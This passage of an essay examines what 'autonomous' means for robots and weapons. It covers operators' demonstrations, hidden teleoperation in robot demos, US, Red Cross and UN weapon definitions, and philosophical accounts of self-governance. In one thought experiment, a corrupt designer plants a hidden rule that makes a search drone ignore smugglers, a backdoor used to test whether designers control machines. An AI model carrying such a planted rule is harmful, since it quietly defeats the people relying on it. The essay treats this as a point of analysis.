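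The operators' interventions are a form of DAgger, but Amin and colleagues doubt that corrections are enough. Taking over mid-movement is disruptive, and even experts can't correct the robot consistently or teach it to be faster overall. Amin and colleagues found corrections useful mainly for large mistakes, and left the robot to learn the finer details through practice.

One of their experiments used no corrections or extra demonstrations. The robot had to fold an orange T-shirt with the collar facing up, starting from a position in which the software trained to copy the operators often got it wrong. After two rounds of 600 attempts, it succeeded 97 per cent of the time. "Transfer" is a poor word for this part of the robot's ability, because no operator had shown it how to avoid that mistake.

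Even so, Amin and colleagues describe the system as "not fully autonomous", because people judged the attempts, intervened in some of them and put things back in place before the next attempt.

People also help robots at work. *The Physical Intelligence Layer* (Physical Intelligence, 2026) gives figures from two companies that use Physical Intelligence's models. Ultra's robots packed customers' orders in a warehouse for a full shift at "96.4% autonomy", and a remote team handled the rest. Weave, the other company, measures autonomy as a share of time. If Ultra does too, people were in control for about 17 minutes of an eight-hour shift. Weave's robots fold clothes in a San Francisco laundromat, and adding Weave's own data to the model's early training halved interventions per load. Both companies had reason to choose flattering figures, but neither claimed that its robots worked without human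 help.

Engineers call such handovers traded control, which Murphy illustrates with an operator telling a robot, "ok, you take it from here". In Ultra's warehouse, control also returns to the operator when the model has difficulty. The next model is trained on these interventions, which gradually reduces the need for operators.

### Operators behind the scenes

If a robot's abilities come from recordings of operators, an audience may find it hard to tell the robot's own work from an operator's, and some companies have made this harder. At an event in October 2024, Tesla's humanoid Optimus robots served drinks and chatted with guests. According to Smartmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, an article on a Czech technology site, people were controlling part of this remotely, and Elon Musk didn't mention it on stage. The evidence is weaker for a 2025 expo, where BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion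 Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* says only that someone "seemingly" caught an Optimus being teleoperated.

The company 1X is open about using human operators for its household robot, NEO. In Expert Mode, an employee wearing a virtual-reality headset guides the robot through a job it can't yet do, and the session helps to train its software. The owner has to schedule each session and give the employee access to the robot. Light rings on the sides of the robot's head change colour while a person is in control. In one of the first demonstrations for journalists, NEO took over a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge, even with an operator controlling every movement.

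Many promotional videos don't make clear whether the robot is acting autonomously. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) examined ten videos by robot makers. Three, all from the company Figure, were labelled as autonomous. One was partially labelled, the makers of five didn't specify, and Token Runner could not check the last. A label is also only the maker's own claim.

Watching a robot move isn't enough to tell whether it is autonomous. UA.News' *Unitree Robotics' Chinese humanoid robot, the Embodied Avatar V3.0 Guardian* (2026) describes robots that copy the punches and somersaults of people wearing motion sensors. Unitree, the maker, claims a delay of as little as 80 milliseconds but hasn't disclosed how it measured this. Few viewers would notice such a delay if the operator were out of frame. The robot would probably fall if it only repeated the movements of a person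 with a different weight and build, so it presumably does some of its own balancing, but the footage doesn't show how much.

A successful performance also does not show how reliable a robot is. The robot in *Achieve What You Imagined* succeeded 43.4 per cent of the time before it practised. If a maker filmed five attempts by a robot with that success rate, there would be about a 94 per cent chance of at least one success to publish.

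Failures are often more informative. A robot that closes its gripper on nothing several times in the same place is probably running software, since an attentive person would try something else. The drone that hovers 5 metres from its spot for a whole flight suggests software control for the same reason. This clue becomes weaker as software gets better at recovering from failures, and Ultra says its robots now choose from a wider range of recovery strategies.

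Cutting the link is a better test, though it has limits as well. NDTV's *Robot Malfunctions And Suffers 'Seizure' At China Conference* (2026) describes a humanoid that fell over and thrashed about on the floor at the World Robot Conference in Beijing in August 2026, after its remote connection reportedly failed. A failure like this suggests that the robot relied on something at the other end of the link, but it doesn't show whether that was a person or a computer. As long as Dennett's brain and its computer copy agreed, nobody could have told from the body's behaviour which was connected.

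### What the software took over

In these cases, "autonomous" describes very different divisions of work between human and machine. The table separates giving commands, having the skill to do the job, and recovering when something goes wrong.

| Case | Commands | Source of the skill | Recovery from error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone2Act's arm | Software | Operator's demonstrations, added to earlier training | Software, with little guidance if the demonstrations rarely go wrong |
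| A drone trained with DAgger | Software | Pilot's flights and later answers | Software, using the pilot's answers |
| π∗0.6 folding T-shirts | Software | Demonstrations, then practice | Software, partly through its own practice |
| Ultra's packing robots | Software for most of a shift | Demonstrations and earlier interventions | Software, with remote staff for the difficult cases |
| NEO in Expert Mode | Remote employee | Remote employee | Remote employee |

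In all these cases, a person chooses the task, though the π∗0.6 model selects some of the steps. Given a request such as "make me an espresso", it generates a smaller instruction, such as picking up the coffee cup, and then generates the movements for it. An operator used to make those intermediate decisions. But the demonstrations never included an operator deciding whether to make coffee, and the practice rewarded only finishing the coffee quickly.

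A later model can do a wider range of tasks, but people still have to tell it which ones to do. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) reports that the model can follow new instructions and do jobs absent from its training data, including folding laundry with a type of robot for which there were no laundry recordings.

Copying an operator's behaviour into software doesn't necessarily move control onto the robot either. In October 2026, Physical Intelligence began offering models that run in the cloud and control customers' own robots. If a laundromat used this service to replace an operator in another building, its robots would still be controlled from another building.

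## What engineers, weapons rules and philosophers call autonomous

A robot that folds a laundromat's clothes under the control of a model in the cloud needs nobody's help while it works, so an engineer would probably call it autonomous. It is not autonomous by Dennett's definition, because its controller is in another building. A drone with a small pilot on board would be autonomous by Dennett's definition, but probably not by the engineer's. "Autonomous" can mean several things, and replacing a machine's operator with software makes the machine autonomous in only some of those senses.

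### Carrying out a task without further help

When engineers call a machine autonomous, they usually mean operational autonomy, which is the ability to carry out a task without further human input. Some earlier input is always needed, because someone has to build the machine, give it a task and switch it on. A washing machine meets the definition once its owner presses the button. The controller can be anywhere, as long as it isn't a person.

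Anyone who claims operational autonomy for a machine should state which task it can do alone, in what conditions and for how long. The search drone can hover without help in a light wind until its battery runs low, but it may need a pilot in a storm, and it can't search by itself unless it has software for that. Ultra's warehouse robots packed orders without help for most of a shift and needed remote staff for the rest.

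The preface to Williams and Scharre's *Autonomous Systems*, a NATO volume for defence policymakers, describes autonomy as a capability that a system has within an arrangement of organisations, policies, guidance and human control. It adds that truly autonomous systems exist only in science fiction. This warning is sensible for machines like the search drone, because a rescue team decides when to launch it, what it should look for and when to end the search. The preface also says that a high level of autonomy is not always desirable, and that the best design for many tasks combines machine and human control.

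Paul Scharre, one of the volume's editors, separates three dimensions of autonomy that people often confuse: the task the machine performs, the human's relation to the machine during the task, and the sophistication of the machine's decision-making. A smoke alarm works with no human involvement and almost no sophistication. A chess program that suggests moves to a player is far more sophisticated, but the player still decides every move. Someone who hears that a weapon has no human in the loop may therefore assume it is sophisticated when its decision-making is closer to a smoke alarm's. The task matters separately because it largely determines how much harm a mistake would do.

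Transferring the pilot's control to the search drone changes the human's relation to the machine and usually requires more sophisticated software, as Dennett and Frankish's four stages illustrate. But the drone's task is still to find the hiker. If the software works, the drone gains operational autonomy for the parts of that task the pilot used to do.

### Who selects the target

Weapons rules concern one kind of task, selecting and engaging (attacking) targets. The 25 January 2023 version of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, as quoted in Sari's *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous weapon is "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected.

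These definitions may soon change. In June 2026, President Trump ordered an updated directive to take account of advances in AI, according to an Associated Press story in Broadband Breakfast, *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026), Tan calls for an update instead.

The International Committee of the Red Cross defines autonomous weapons in nearly the same way, as weapons that select and engage one or more targets without human intervention. This has to mean that no human intervenes in the selecting and engaging. If it ruled out all human intervention, the definition would cover nothing, because somebody has to launch or place every weapon.

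The meaning of "selecting" a target is less clear. Sari points out that most definitions depend on the word "select", yet no authoritative account of it exists. The usual assumption is that an operator gives the weapon a target profile, such as a type of military vehicle, and the weapon searches an area for things that match. Similarly, a customer who orders a dozen red apples chooses the kind of apple but leaves the grocer to pick the individual ones.

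If selecting a target includes choosing the kind of target, then people take part in the selection even when the weapon is autonomous. If selecting means only picking out the individual vehicle, the machine does all of it, but then the definition ignores what people contributed. Sari thinks it is more useful to ask how the operator and the system divide the work.

That division involves many more people than the operator. In NATO doctrine, selection has many stages. The alliance's political council decides which sets of targets the military may consider. Staff gather intelligence on the candidates and check its quality, and a formal review determines whether each one is a lawful target. The candidates that pass are ranked by how well striking them would serve the commander's aims. Finally, the crew confirms that the object in front of them is the one on the approved list. Computers now help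 at every stage, but according to Sari, no existing system automates the whole process, and for the foreseeable future autonomous weapons are likely to take over only tasks near its end.

The pilot of an armed drone therefore never did most of the target selection. Software that replaces the pilot takes over only the pilot's share of it. Whether the weapon then becomes autonomous under the US definition depends on whether that share included picking the individual target.

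### The definition in Geneva

The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its member states set up a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS). After years of trying to agree on what such a system is, the group had provisionally agreed on a description by the end of 2025. The group's *Rolling text* (2025) describes a combination of weapons and technological components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. It adds that a weapon still fits the description if a human operator sets the parameters of its targets.

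States also disputed the word "lethal". According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, New Zealand, Brazil, Switzerland and many other states considered it unnecessary because lethality is an effect of a weapon rather than a characteristic, and the laws of war don't classify weapons by it. The draft kept the word but provided that a weapon isn't excluded from the description just because someone can use it without killing anyone.

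The group adopted its final report by consensus in September 2026. Paragraph 25 contains what the chair called a "working characterization" of these weapons. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, he explained that the group understood this characterization to depend on what a system is capable of doing. He said the group had considered but not adopted proposals based on a system's purpose or primary function.

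The chair also explained that a "specific group of targets" is one that the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation they have identified. Setting a category within which the system selects the objects to attack doesn't take a weapon outside the characterization. Someone who chooses "any tank in this valley", rather than "those four tanks", therefore leaves the selection to the machine.

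The US definition of a semi-autonomous weapon, by contrast, refers to what the weapon is intended to engage. Suppose an army sends a drone after one particular truck, but the drone's software could also find trucks by itself. The drone might count as semi-autonomous under the US definition because its users intend it to attack only the chosen truck. On the chair's explanation, the unused ability would seem to bring it within the UN characterization. The UN test is harder to evade, since intentions are easy to declare, but it requires inspectors or lawyers to know what the software can do, including functions nobody is using.

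States disagreed about how much they had settled. In another United Nations transcript, Nigeria praises the characterization as functional and technologically neutral. Turkey said for the record that it considered the paragraph descriptive and without prejudice to any future understanding. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots told Reuters that states had substantially diluted the text in the final hours. The Reuters story, published in the Straits Times as *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, reports that the definition appeared to be among the weakened parts.

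The experts recommended that the convention's Seventh Review Conference consider and endorse their text. That conference ended in the early hours of 21 November 2026. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the conference gave a group of experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* says around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this. Decisions under the convention require consensus, so one country can block them.

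Neither account reports that the conference adopted a definition, so the non-binding September characterization is the closest to an agreed definition.

### Five weapons

The table compares the definitions, including Dennett's, by applying the wording of each to five weapons. The entries are interpretations of that wording, not official rulings on any weapon.

| Weapon | Controls its own course by feedback? | US directive (2023) | Red Cross | UN characterization |
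|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sea mine that explodes when a ship hits it | No | Outside its scope | Arguably autonomous | Doubtful, because the mine identifies nothing |
| Homing missile fired at a chosen ship | Yes | Semi-autonomous | Not autonomous | Not autonomous |
| Drone that follows a chosen truck after losing its link | Yes | Semi-autonomous | Not autonomous, if it keeps to that truck | Not autonomous, unless it can also choose another |
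| Loitering munition that picks its own target | Yes | Autonomous | Autonomous | Autonomous |
| Armed drone whose operator approves every strike by reflex | Either way | Not autonomous | Not autonomous | Not autonomous, unless it can also strike without approval |

Even a device as simple as the mine may count as autonomous under the weapons definitions. Once sailors have laid it, no human decides which ship it will sink. Whether the mine "selects" the ship depends on how much the word implies. Sari says that selecting involves alternatives, criteria for telling them apart, and a decision. The mine's only criterion is whether something has hit it hard enough. The US directive avoids the problem by excluding mines. The word "identify" in the UN text may exclude this mine too, though probably not one that responds only to a certain kind of ship.

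By Dennett's standard, the mine resembles a bullet, because nothing on board corrects what it does. It might still count as an autonomous weapon, even though it doesn't control itself. The homing missile does steer itself, but it might not count as one, because a person chose the ship it steers to. Local control is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for autonomy as weapons rules use the term.

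The drone that has lost its link is harder to classify, because its operator can no longer call off the attack. All three definitions depend on who chose the target, so none reclassifies the drone just because the link failed. A delegate in one United Nations transcript defends this approach, objecting to a draft that also mentioned the moment of engagement. The delegate argues that once the people responsible have determined the target, a human has already made the critical judgement.

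That seems right for a flight of a few seconds. Over ten minutes, the truck might drive from an empty road into a crowded market. It would still be the truck the operator chose, but the operator chose it when nobody else was nearby. Sari's paper cites researchers who consider it an open question how long such an assessment stays valid after someone activates the weapon.

It can also be unclear what counts as the same target. If the truck passes behind a barn and a similar truck comes out, the drone might follow the second one. A human pilot could make the same mistake, but software built to resume with whatever looks most like the original is matching objects against a profile, as the loitering munition does. Whether the drone is following a chosen target or choosing a matching one therefore depends on details of the software that the operator may not know.

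A loitering munition waits over an area until it finds something to attack. If it picks the individual target itself, it is the clearest case in the table, because all three definitions count it as autonomous even if an operator has told it what kind of thing to look for.

The last weapon is the hardest case for the definitions, because a person intervenes before every strike but contributes almost nothing. Suppose software proposes 100 targets, of which 10 are mistakes. An operator who examines each target for two minutes and catches 8 of the mistakes needs 3 hours and 20 minutes. An operator who presses "approve" after five seconds on each approves all 100 targets, including the 10 mistakes, in less than nine minutes, and a timer set to press the button after five seconds would do the same.

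Replacing the operator with the timer would make this weapon autonomous under all three definitions without changing any of its strikes. This is because the definitions depend on whether a person intervenes, not on whether what the person sees affects what the person does. A controller has to use feedback. The reflexive operator receives the information and has the power to act on it, but the information makes no difference to the command. Dennett's disconnected brain had the opposite problem, since its commands depended on what the body sensed but had no effect.

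Unlike the timer, the operator might still break the habit if something shocking, such as a school bus, appeared on the screen, but it would be unwise to rely on this. Sari notes that some automated systems leave the human decision open, while others may reduce it to confirmation. The US directive requires designs that allow people "to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but people may not exercise the judgement a design allows. Demands for meaningful human control are partly a response to this gap.

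Scharre's dimensions don't distinguish the careful operator from the reflexive one either, at least if the human's relation to the machine means only the human's formal place in the loop. The task and the software are the same, and in both cases a human must approve each strike.

### What armed forces had handed over by 2026

Armed forces have long used fire-and-forget missiles, which control their own final approach, and some have for decades used weapons that also choose individual targets. The US Navy's Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that defends ships, entered service in 1980, and more than twenty other countries later adopted it. Sari says it searches for, evaluates, tracks and fires at threats, then checks the result, all without operator input during the engagement. Forces have so far used such systems mainly against missiles and military aircraft in places with few civilians. Sari expects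 advances in AI and sensors to extend their use to more kinds of targets and places.

Much less is certain about recent wars. The Carnegie Endowment's *Understanding the Global Debate on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2024) said that reports from Ukraine, Libya, and Israel and Palestine suggested weapons with some autonomous capabilities might already be in use, and gave Saker Scout, Kargu-II and Gospel as examples. On Sari's account, Gospel is a decision-support system rather than a weapon, since it suggests targets to analysts but doesn't attack anything. It therefore belongs with the problem of the reflexive operator, not with the loitering munition.

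By September 2026, Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) had referred to growing reports that armies had already deployed autonomous weapons on the battlefield. Reuters mentioned alarm about their use in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East. These summaries by campaigners and journalists don't establish who or what chose the target in any particular attack. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) says armed forces are building more autonomous capabilities into their systems, but public information doesn't always show how far humans were involved in individual attacks.

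Footage of a drone strike, like a video of a robot, doesn't reliably show whether a person is in control. Even proof that the drone steered itself wouldn't show that it chose its target. The army that used it has reasons to keep secret how the target was chosen, and the drone's maker may have reasons to exaggerate its autonomy.

Official statements are clearer about policy than about practice. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story, reports that the US military revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it. According to the revised doctrine, current practice is "human in the loop", meaning that a human initiates actions, while in future systems AI would initiate actions and humans would monitor them. The doctrine also says the speed of future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official told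 Bloomberg that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets.

That statement is about AI, and not all autonomous weapons use AI. It therefore doesn't rule out American weapons that select targets by themselves, such as Phalanx. The evidence indicates that by 2026, onboard steering in the last phase was long established and onboard target selection was established in some defensive systems, but it was unclear how widely onboard target selection was used elsewhere.

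### Governing oneself

Most philosophers who discuss autonomy have a different question in mind from these military ones. Pim Haselager argues in *Robotics, philosophy and the problems of autonomy* that roboticists came to use the word for performing tasks independently, while philosophers use it for the capacity to choose one's own goals. He thinks this difference prevents a straightforward debate about whether machines are autonomous. A roboticist who calls the search drone autonomous and a philosopher who says it isn't can both be right and agree about everything the drone does.

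Wheeler distinguishes the two senses by describing a milder kind of self-governing AI, which includes self-driving cars and autonomous weapons. These systems are autonomous in the sense that people cede significant control to them within a certain domain. This sense is close to operational autonomy but emphasizes the control people give up, so transferring an operator's control to a machine makes a system autonomous in this sense almost by definition. Wheeler thinks this milder kind may deserve attention sooner than the demanding kind because such systems already exist and make decisions with serious consequences.

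Some accounts fall between the mild and the demanding senses. Wheeler starts from the work of Margaret Boden, a philosopher of AI, who asked three questions about the mechanisms that direct a system's behaviour:

- How far has the system's own experience shaped them?
- How far did they arise within the system, instead of being imposed by a designer?
- How far can the system reflect on them and change them?

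Wheeler treats the answers as coordinates in an "autonomy space", so a system may be more autonomous in one respect than in another. His example for the second question is a computer simulation of flocking birds. Each bird follows three rules, roughly to avoid getting too close to its neighbours, to avoid getting too far from them, and to match their speed. The flock steers round obstacles and stays together, although no bird leads it and none of the rules is about flocks. Wheeler adds that self-organisation isn't enough for an agent's autonomy, since chemical reactions and slime moulds also organise themselves.

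On Boden's scale, Dennett and Frankish's four stages form a real progression. The Recogniser scores low on all three questions because its architecture is fixed and engineers tune it. The Regulator scores higher on the first two because it produces new detectors in response to what happened on earlier flights. The Ruminator can also examine its own reactions, so it gets some score on the third. The scale therefore supports Dennett and Frankish's idea of gradual emancipation better than defining autonomy as local control does, although engineers could also give a piloted drone detectors that learn from experience.

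Wheeler argues that an agent can score high on all three questions and still not be fully autonomous. To be fully autonomous, it must also be able to form its own plan of life and revise it in light of experience. The Ruminator can revise only its search methods.

People have personal autonomy when they govern themselves by aims or reasons that are their own, but philosophers disagree about what makes an aim or reason someone's own. Immanuel Kant, in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), called a will autonomous when it obeys a law that it gives itself through reason. A shopkeeper who charges fair prices only because cheating would lose customers is following self-interest. To act autonomously, the shopkeeper would have to charge fair prices because of a principle that everyone could follow, even when cheating was profitable.

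People who do what they most want don't meet this very demanding standard, even if nobody else controls them. The Ruminator compares two bends in a river and goes to the nearer one, but it doesn't check whether everyone could follow the principle behind its choice. Moving the pilot's work on board doesn't change this, because the drone takes over the flying, not any sense of duty that led the pilot to go out in bad weather.

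Harry Frankfurt's account, in "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971), requires less. Frankfurt compares two drug addicts. Both want the drug, but one also wants not to act on that desire, and feels defeated when he does. Frankfurt thought that caring about which of one's desires leads to action is essential to being a person. He used the word "wanton" for a creature that has desires but doesn't care which of them it acts on.

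The Recogniser is at best what Frankfurt calls a wanton, because its controllers for approaching and for flying home compete for the rotors and nothing on board favours either outcome. The Ruminator might be more than a wanton, because it can represent its own tendency to fly home. Engineers could add a program that favours approaching whenever a hiker may be in danger and raises the approach controller's output. The drone would then have something with the same structure as a higher-order desire.

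Having desires about one's own desires may not be enough for autonomy, even in people. A hypnotist could give someone both a desire for a drug and a desire to be moved by that desire, and the person would hardly be self-governing. If a still higher desire has to approve the second one, the same question arises about that desire, and so on endlessly. Many philosophers therefore add a condition about how the person came to have these attitudes or whether the person can revise them. Wheeler describes a fully autonomous agent as having a set of higher-order desires, values and beliefs, which are often taken to partly define the self, and as able to add to that set in response to experience and evidence.

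Transferring a pilot's control to a drone doesn't by itself give the drone values or the ability to refuse a mission. The pilot presumably had both, but they aren't in the recordings of the pilot's stick movements. Engineers might someday build a machine with attitudes of the right kind, if they knew what that required, but they would be adding something that was never part of the pilot's control of the flight.

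### Systems that produce themselves

Haselager suggests that roboticists and philosophers could make progress on a question they share, which is what makes a system's goals its own. In his view, the goals belong to the system because of its body, and in particular because it continually works to keep that body stable.

This is close to a biological sense of the word, constitutive autonomy, which the biologist Francisco Varela developed in *Principles of Biological Autonomy* (1979). A system has constitutive autonomy when its activity produces and maintains the system itself. As Wheeler summarises the idea, an autonomous system is a network of interdependent processes. Their activity keeps producing the boundary that makes the network a single thing, and determines which outside disturbances the system can undergo while remaining viable.

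A living cell is the standard example. Its membrane keeps in the molecules that the cell's chemistry needs, and that chemistry makes the material that renews the membrane, so each fails without the other. An observer therefore doesn't decide what counts as inside the cell. A drone has no such boundary, so the problem of where to draw one around the drone and its computer remains.

Flying does not produce the search drone's frame, rotors or software, and the drone is still a drone after a month switched off. Flying home to recharge comes closest to what a cell does, because it allows the drone to keep working. But people made the battery and will replace it when it wears out. Even a drone that changed its own rotors would depend on a factory for the new ones.

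If Haselager is right, a bacterium swimming towards sugar has a goal of its own in a way that the drone looking for a hiker does not. That difference is plausible, but having a goal in this sense is far from personal autonomy. A bacterium has no values, can't reconsider anything, and isn't held responsible for an infection. Wheeler warns that the connection between this technical notion and the one used in ethics still has to be worked out. One can also doubt that self-production is necessary for having aims of one's own. A person kept alive by machines that did most of the body's upkeep could still decide to change careers or forgive a friend.

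Replacing the pilot with software has no effect on the drone's constitutive autonomy, because the drone still makes none of its own parts.

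## Whether the designer still controls the machine

Suppose software now does everything the search drone's pilot used to do. The drone still looks for hikers only because its engineers gave it that goal, which it cannot abandon. A critic could say that the drone is still under human control, because control has merely passed from the pilot, who steered it minute by minute, to the programmer, who steers it through decisions made before takeoff.

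### From the pilot to the programmer

The objection has three premises:

1. The drone's designers chose the goals it acts on, and the drone cannot reject them.
2. Anyone who chooses an agent's goals in this way controls what the agent does.
3. A system that another agent controls is not autonomous.

If all three premises are true, the drone isn't autonomous, even if nobody ever sends it another command. Dennett and Frankish can hardly reject the third, since they wanted a drone controlled by no agent but itself. The first is true of nearly every machine in use. The dispute is therefore about the second premise, that choosing an agent's goals amounts to controlling the agent.

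An android imagined by the philosopher Susan Wolf seems to show that a designer still controls the machine. *Wolf's Argument and the Problem of Original Agency*, from Texas A&M University–Corpus Christi, describes an android that passes for a human being, although a programmer determines its actions, choices and even thoughts. Wolf thinks it would not be rational to resent or thank the android as we do other people, and that we should regard it as a mechanic regards a car. It makes choices only because somebody programmed it to make them, so it is "only a vehicle for carrying out the plans" of its programmer.

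However, Wolf's programmer never stops working, and sets the android's responses from day to day or even from moment to moment. To choose a fitting answer to a question, the programmer has to know what the android has just heard, so information must flow to the programmer and commands must flow back. This makes the android a remotely operated vehicle in human form. Texas A&M University–Corpus Christi concludes that anger at the android is reasonable because it is really anger at the operator. Wolf's example shows how little autonomy a machine has while someone is operating it, but it doesn't show that a programmer who has finished and left is in the same position as an operator.

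The same text then describes a programmer who does leave the machine to itself. Ted, a paranoid survivalist, rigs a gun with strings and pulleys so that it fires at anyone who opens his door. Later he builds an armed robot that compares every face it sees with a database of friends. The robot adds a face whenever Ted opens the door and talks to someone in a normal tone, so it spares the regular postman and kills his substitute. Ted is the one who should go to a psychiatric hospital, and sending the robot there would make no more sense than sending the strings and pulleys.

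According to the text, anything designed and programmed has only derived agency, which it gets from its maker, so no machine can be an agent. Training a machine with rewards wouldn't change this, because its agency would derive from whoever gave the rewards. Behaviour that surprised the designer wouldn't change it either, because a machine with a complicated design has still been designed.

But Ted's guilt doesn't mean he controls the robot. He may be asleep when the substitute postman arrives, and he can't call off the attack if he doesn't know about it. Someone who fires a rifle into a crowd is also to blame for what the bullet does, although nobody controls the bullet once it has been fired.

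### A designer who has gone home

Dennett's distinction between causing and controlling answers the objection. Suppose one of the drone's designers secretly works for smugglers who cross the valley at night. She adds a rule that makes the drone ignore anyone with a blue rucksack, then leaves the company and loses access to the software. For a year the smugglers carry blue rucksacks and the drone flies past them. Then they switch to red ones, and the drone reports them to the rescue team.

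The designer would like the drone to ignore red rucksacks too, but she doesn't know that it has detected any, and she couldn't change the rule if she did. A pilot in the smugglers' pay would have ignored them. The designer no longer controls the drone, although she caused it to behave as it does and it may go on ignoring blue rucksacks for years.

Dennett (2017), in *Response to De Caro, Lavazza, Lemos, and Pereboom*, applies the same idea to people. He asks readers to think of themselves as drones with onboard control, autonomous in the sense that "no other agent is controlling you". His critics had objected that factors beyond a person's control made her the way she is. Dennett accepts this but thinks the objection fails, because "a controller cannot control everything and hence cannot control all of its own controls". A pilot, for example, can control a drone without controlling the wind.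 The idea goes back to *Elbow Room* (1984).

If shaping a controller were enough to control the machine it operates, the search drone's pilot would never have controlled the drone. The pilot's parents and flying instructors would have controlled it by shaping the pilot, and so would their own parents and teachers by shaping them. No one would say this about the pilot, so the critic needs to explain why the programmer's case is different.

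One possible reason is that designers may foresee their machines' behavior much better than parents foresee their children's. Suppose the corrupt designer had a perfect simulation of the valley for the next ten years. She could run it, see the drone report the red rucksacks, change the rule and run it again until the drone never reported a smuggler. She would then need no feedback from the real drone, because she would have got it all from the simulation before the first flight. It seems wrong to say that she merely caused the result.

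Dennett comes close to conceding this. He compares chance events in a person's life to lottery tickets, and says they might as well all be in the brain from birth, provided nobody can discover them in advance. He also admits that if he were playing rock-paper-scissors for high stakes against an all-knowing, all-powerful god, he would want determinism to be false. A designer with perfect foresight would be in the god's position.

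Real designers can't predict every situation a drone will face. Suppose a designer could predict the drone's situation one minute ahead with 95 per cent accuracy, and each minute's prediction depended on the one before. The chance of predicting a whole hour correctly would be 0.95⁶⁰, which is less than 5 per cent. Engineers therefore put a controller on board instead of a fixed list of movements, because they need the drone to respond well to situations they can't predict. To the extent that they can't predict those situations, they don't control what the drone does in them.

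Many designers also continue to monitor and update their machines. Suppose the drone's maker collects its flight records and sends out new software every month. If the corrupt designer still worked there, she could read about the red rucksacks and add them to her rule. She would receive feedback and act on it, just more slowly than a pilot. She couldn't save a smuggler whom the drone had already spotted, but she would control how it treated rucksacks from one month to the next. The makers of the warehouse robots have the same kind of control when they use the remote staff's interventions to train the next model.

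Dennett's answer succeeds if the machine's designers can't observe or change it and couldn't foresee what it would do. If the machine receives regular updates, the objection is partly right, because control has passed from a pilot to a slower controller at the company.

### Goals that somebody else installed

Critics can also drop the claim that designers control the drone and argue instead that its goals are not its own. If personal autonomy requires acting on one's own goals, a drone without goals of its own lacks it, whether or not anyone is controlling it at the moment.

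Derk Pereboom, a philosopher who thinks nobody has the kind of free will needed to deserve blame, criticizes Dennett's account but accepts much of it. In *Response to Daniel Dennett on Free Will Skepticism* (2017), he agrees that people can shape, control and cause their actions even if earlier events determine everything they do. But he denies that this kind of control could make them deserve blame simply for having done wrong.

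His argument begins with a man called Plum, who kills White for selfish reasons. A team of neuroscientists can alter Plum's brain at any time using a radio-like technology. Just before Plum starts thinking about what to do, they press a button that makes his reasoning strongly egoistic, knowing that he will then decide to kill White. He would not have killed White if they had not pressed it.

Pereboom makes Plum meet the conditions that philosophers like Dennett set for responsibility. Plum wants to be moved by the desire he acts on. His reasoning is in character, since he is often selfish, though he sometimes restrains himself for moral reasons. He would have spared White if his reasons had been different in certain ways, and his desire to kill White wasn't irresistible. Pereboom still thinks Plum doesn't deserve blame. He then describes cases gradually closer to ordinary life, and challenges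 his opponents to find a relevant difference between any case and the next.

The drone allows a similar series. Suppose that it passes over a person in a green jacket and flies on, because the weights in its software favour colour over heat. It could have got those weights in four ways:

- A technician in a van set them by radio a second earlier, knowing what the drone would do.
- The technician set them in the workshop, months before the flight.
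- The rescue team trained the drone for a season, and its weights settled at those values.
- A fault in a memory chip happened to leave those values behind.

The drone's processing during the decision is the same in every case. Only the technician in the van can still change the weights during the flight, and that difference from the workshop matters to whether another agent controls the drone. But it seems odd that a few months should matter so much to whether the choice was the drone's own. If the technician's interference by radio means the choice isn't the drone's own, interference in the workshop presumably does too.

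Dennett writes that he isn't sure why Pereboom's argument should be a problem for him. He would prefer philosophers to spend less time on neuroscientists who manipulate people and more on how friends, laws and policies help or hinder people's decisions. That seems good advice for judging people, who are rarely manipulated in this way, but it helps less with machines, because engineers routinely and deliberately install their goals.

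The philosopher Alfred Mele defines autonomy partly by the history of a person's values. In his example, Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day and loves it. Her colleague Beth is equally talented, but after years of reflection she values many things above philosophy. Their dean wants Beth to work like Ann. When persuasion fails, he hires brainwashers, who secretly remove Beth's values and replace them with Ann's. Beth now loves her long days, and if she examined her values, she would approve of them as Ann does. Mele says that Ann is autonomous and Beth isn't, although nothing in their present psychology explains the difference.

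On Mele's account, a value is compelled if the person can't get rid of it, even by arranging circumstances that would weaken it, and didn't bring about that inability herself. Because of the last condition, a smoker who chose to have a hypnotist give her a permanent disgust for cigarettes could still be autonomous in avoiding them.

In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, Hakli and Mäkelä use Mele's account to argue against holding robots responsible. They note that critics usually point to an ability robots lack, such as the capacity to suffer, and that roboticists reply that they can build it into the next generation. Hakli and Mäkelä therefore assume the roboticists succeed, and imagine a robot with consciousness and emotions that can reflect on its values and adopt those with the best reasons behind them. They still think it may not be autonomous, because engineers gave it its character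 much as the brainwashers gave Beth hers.

Unlike Beth, a new robot has no earlier values for anyone to remove. Mele anticipated this with the case of a devil who creates an agent with certain values already fixed. The devil overrides nothing, because the agent did not exist before, but Mele still counts the values as compelled. Hakli and Mäkelä class robots with such agents.

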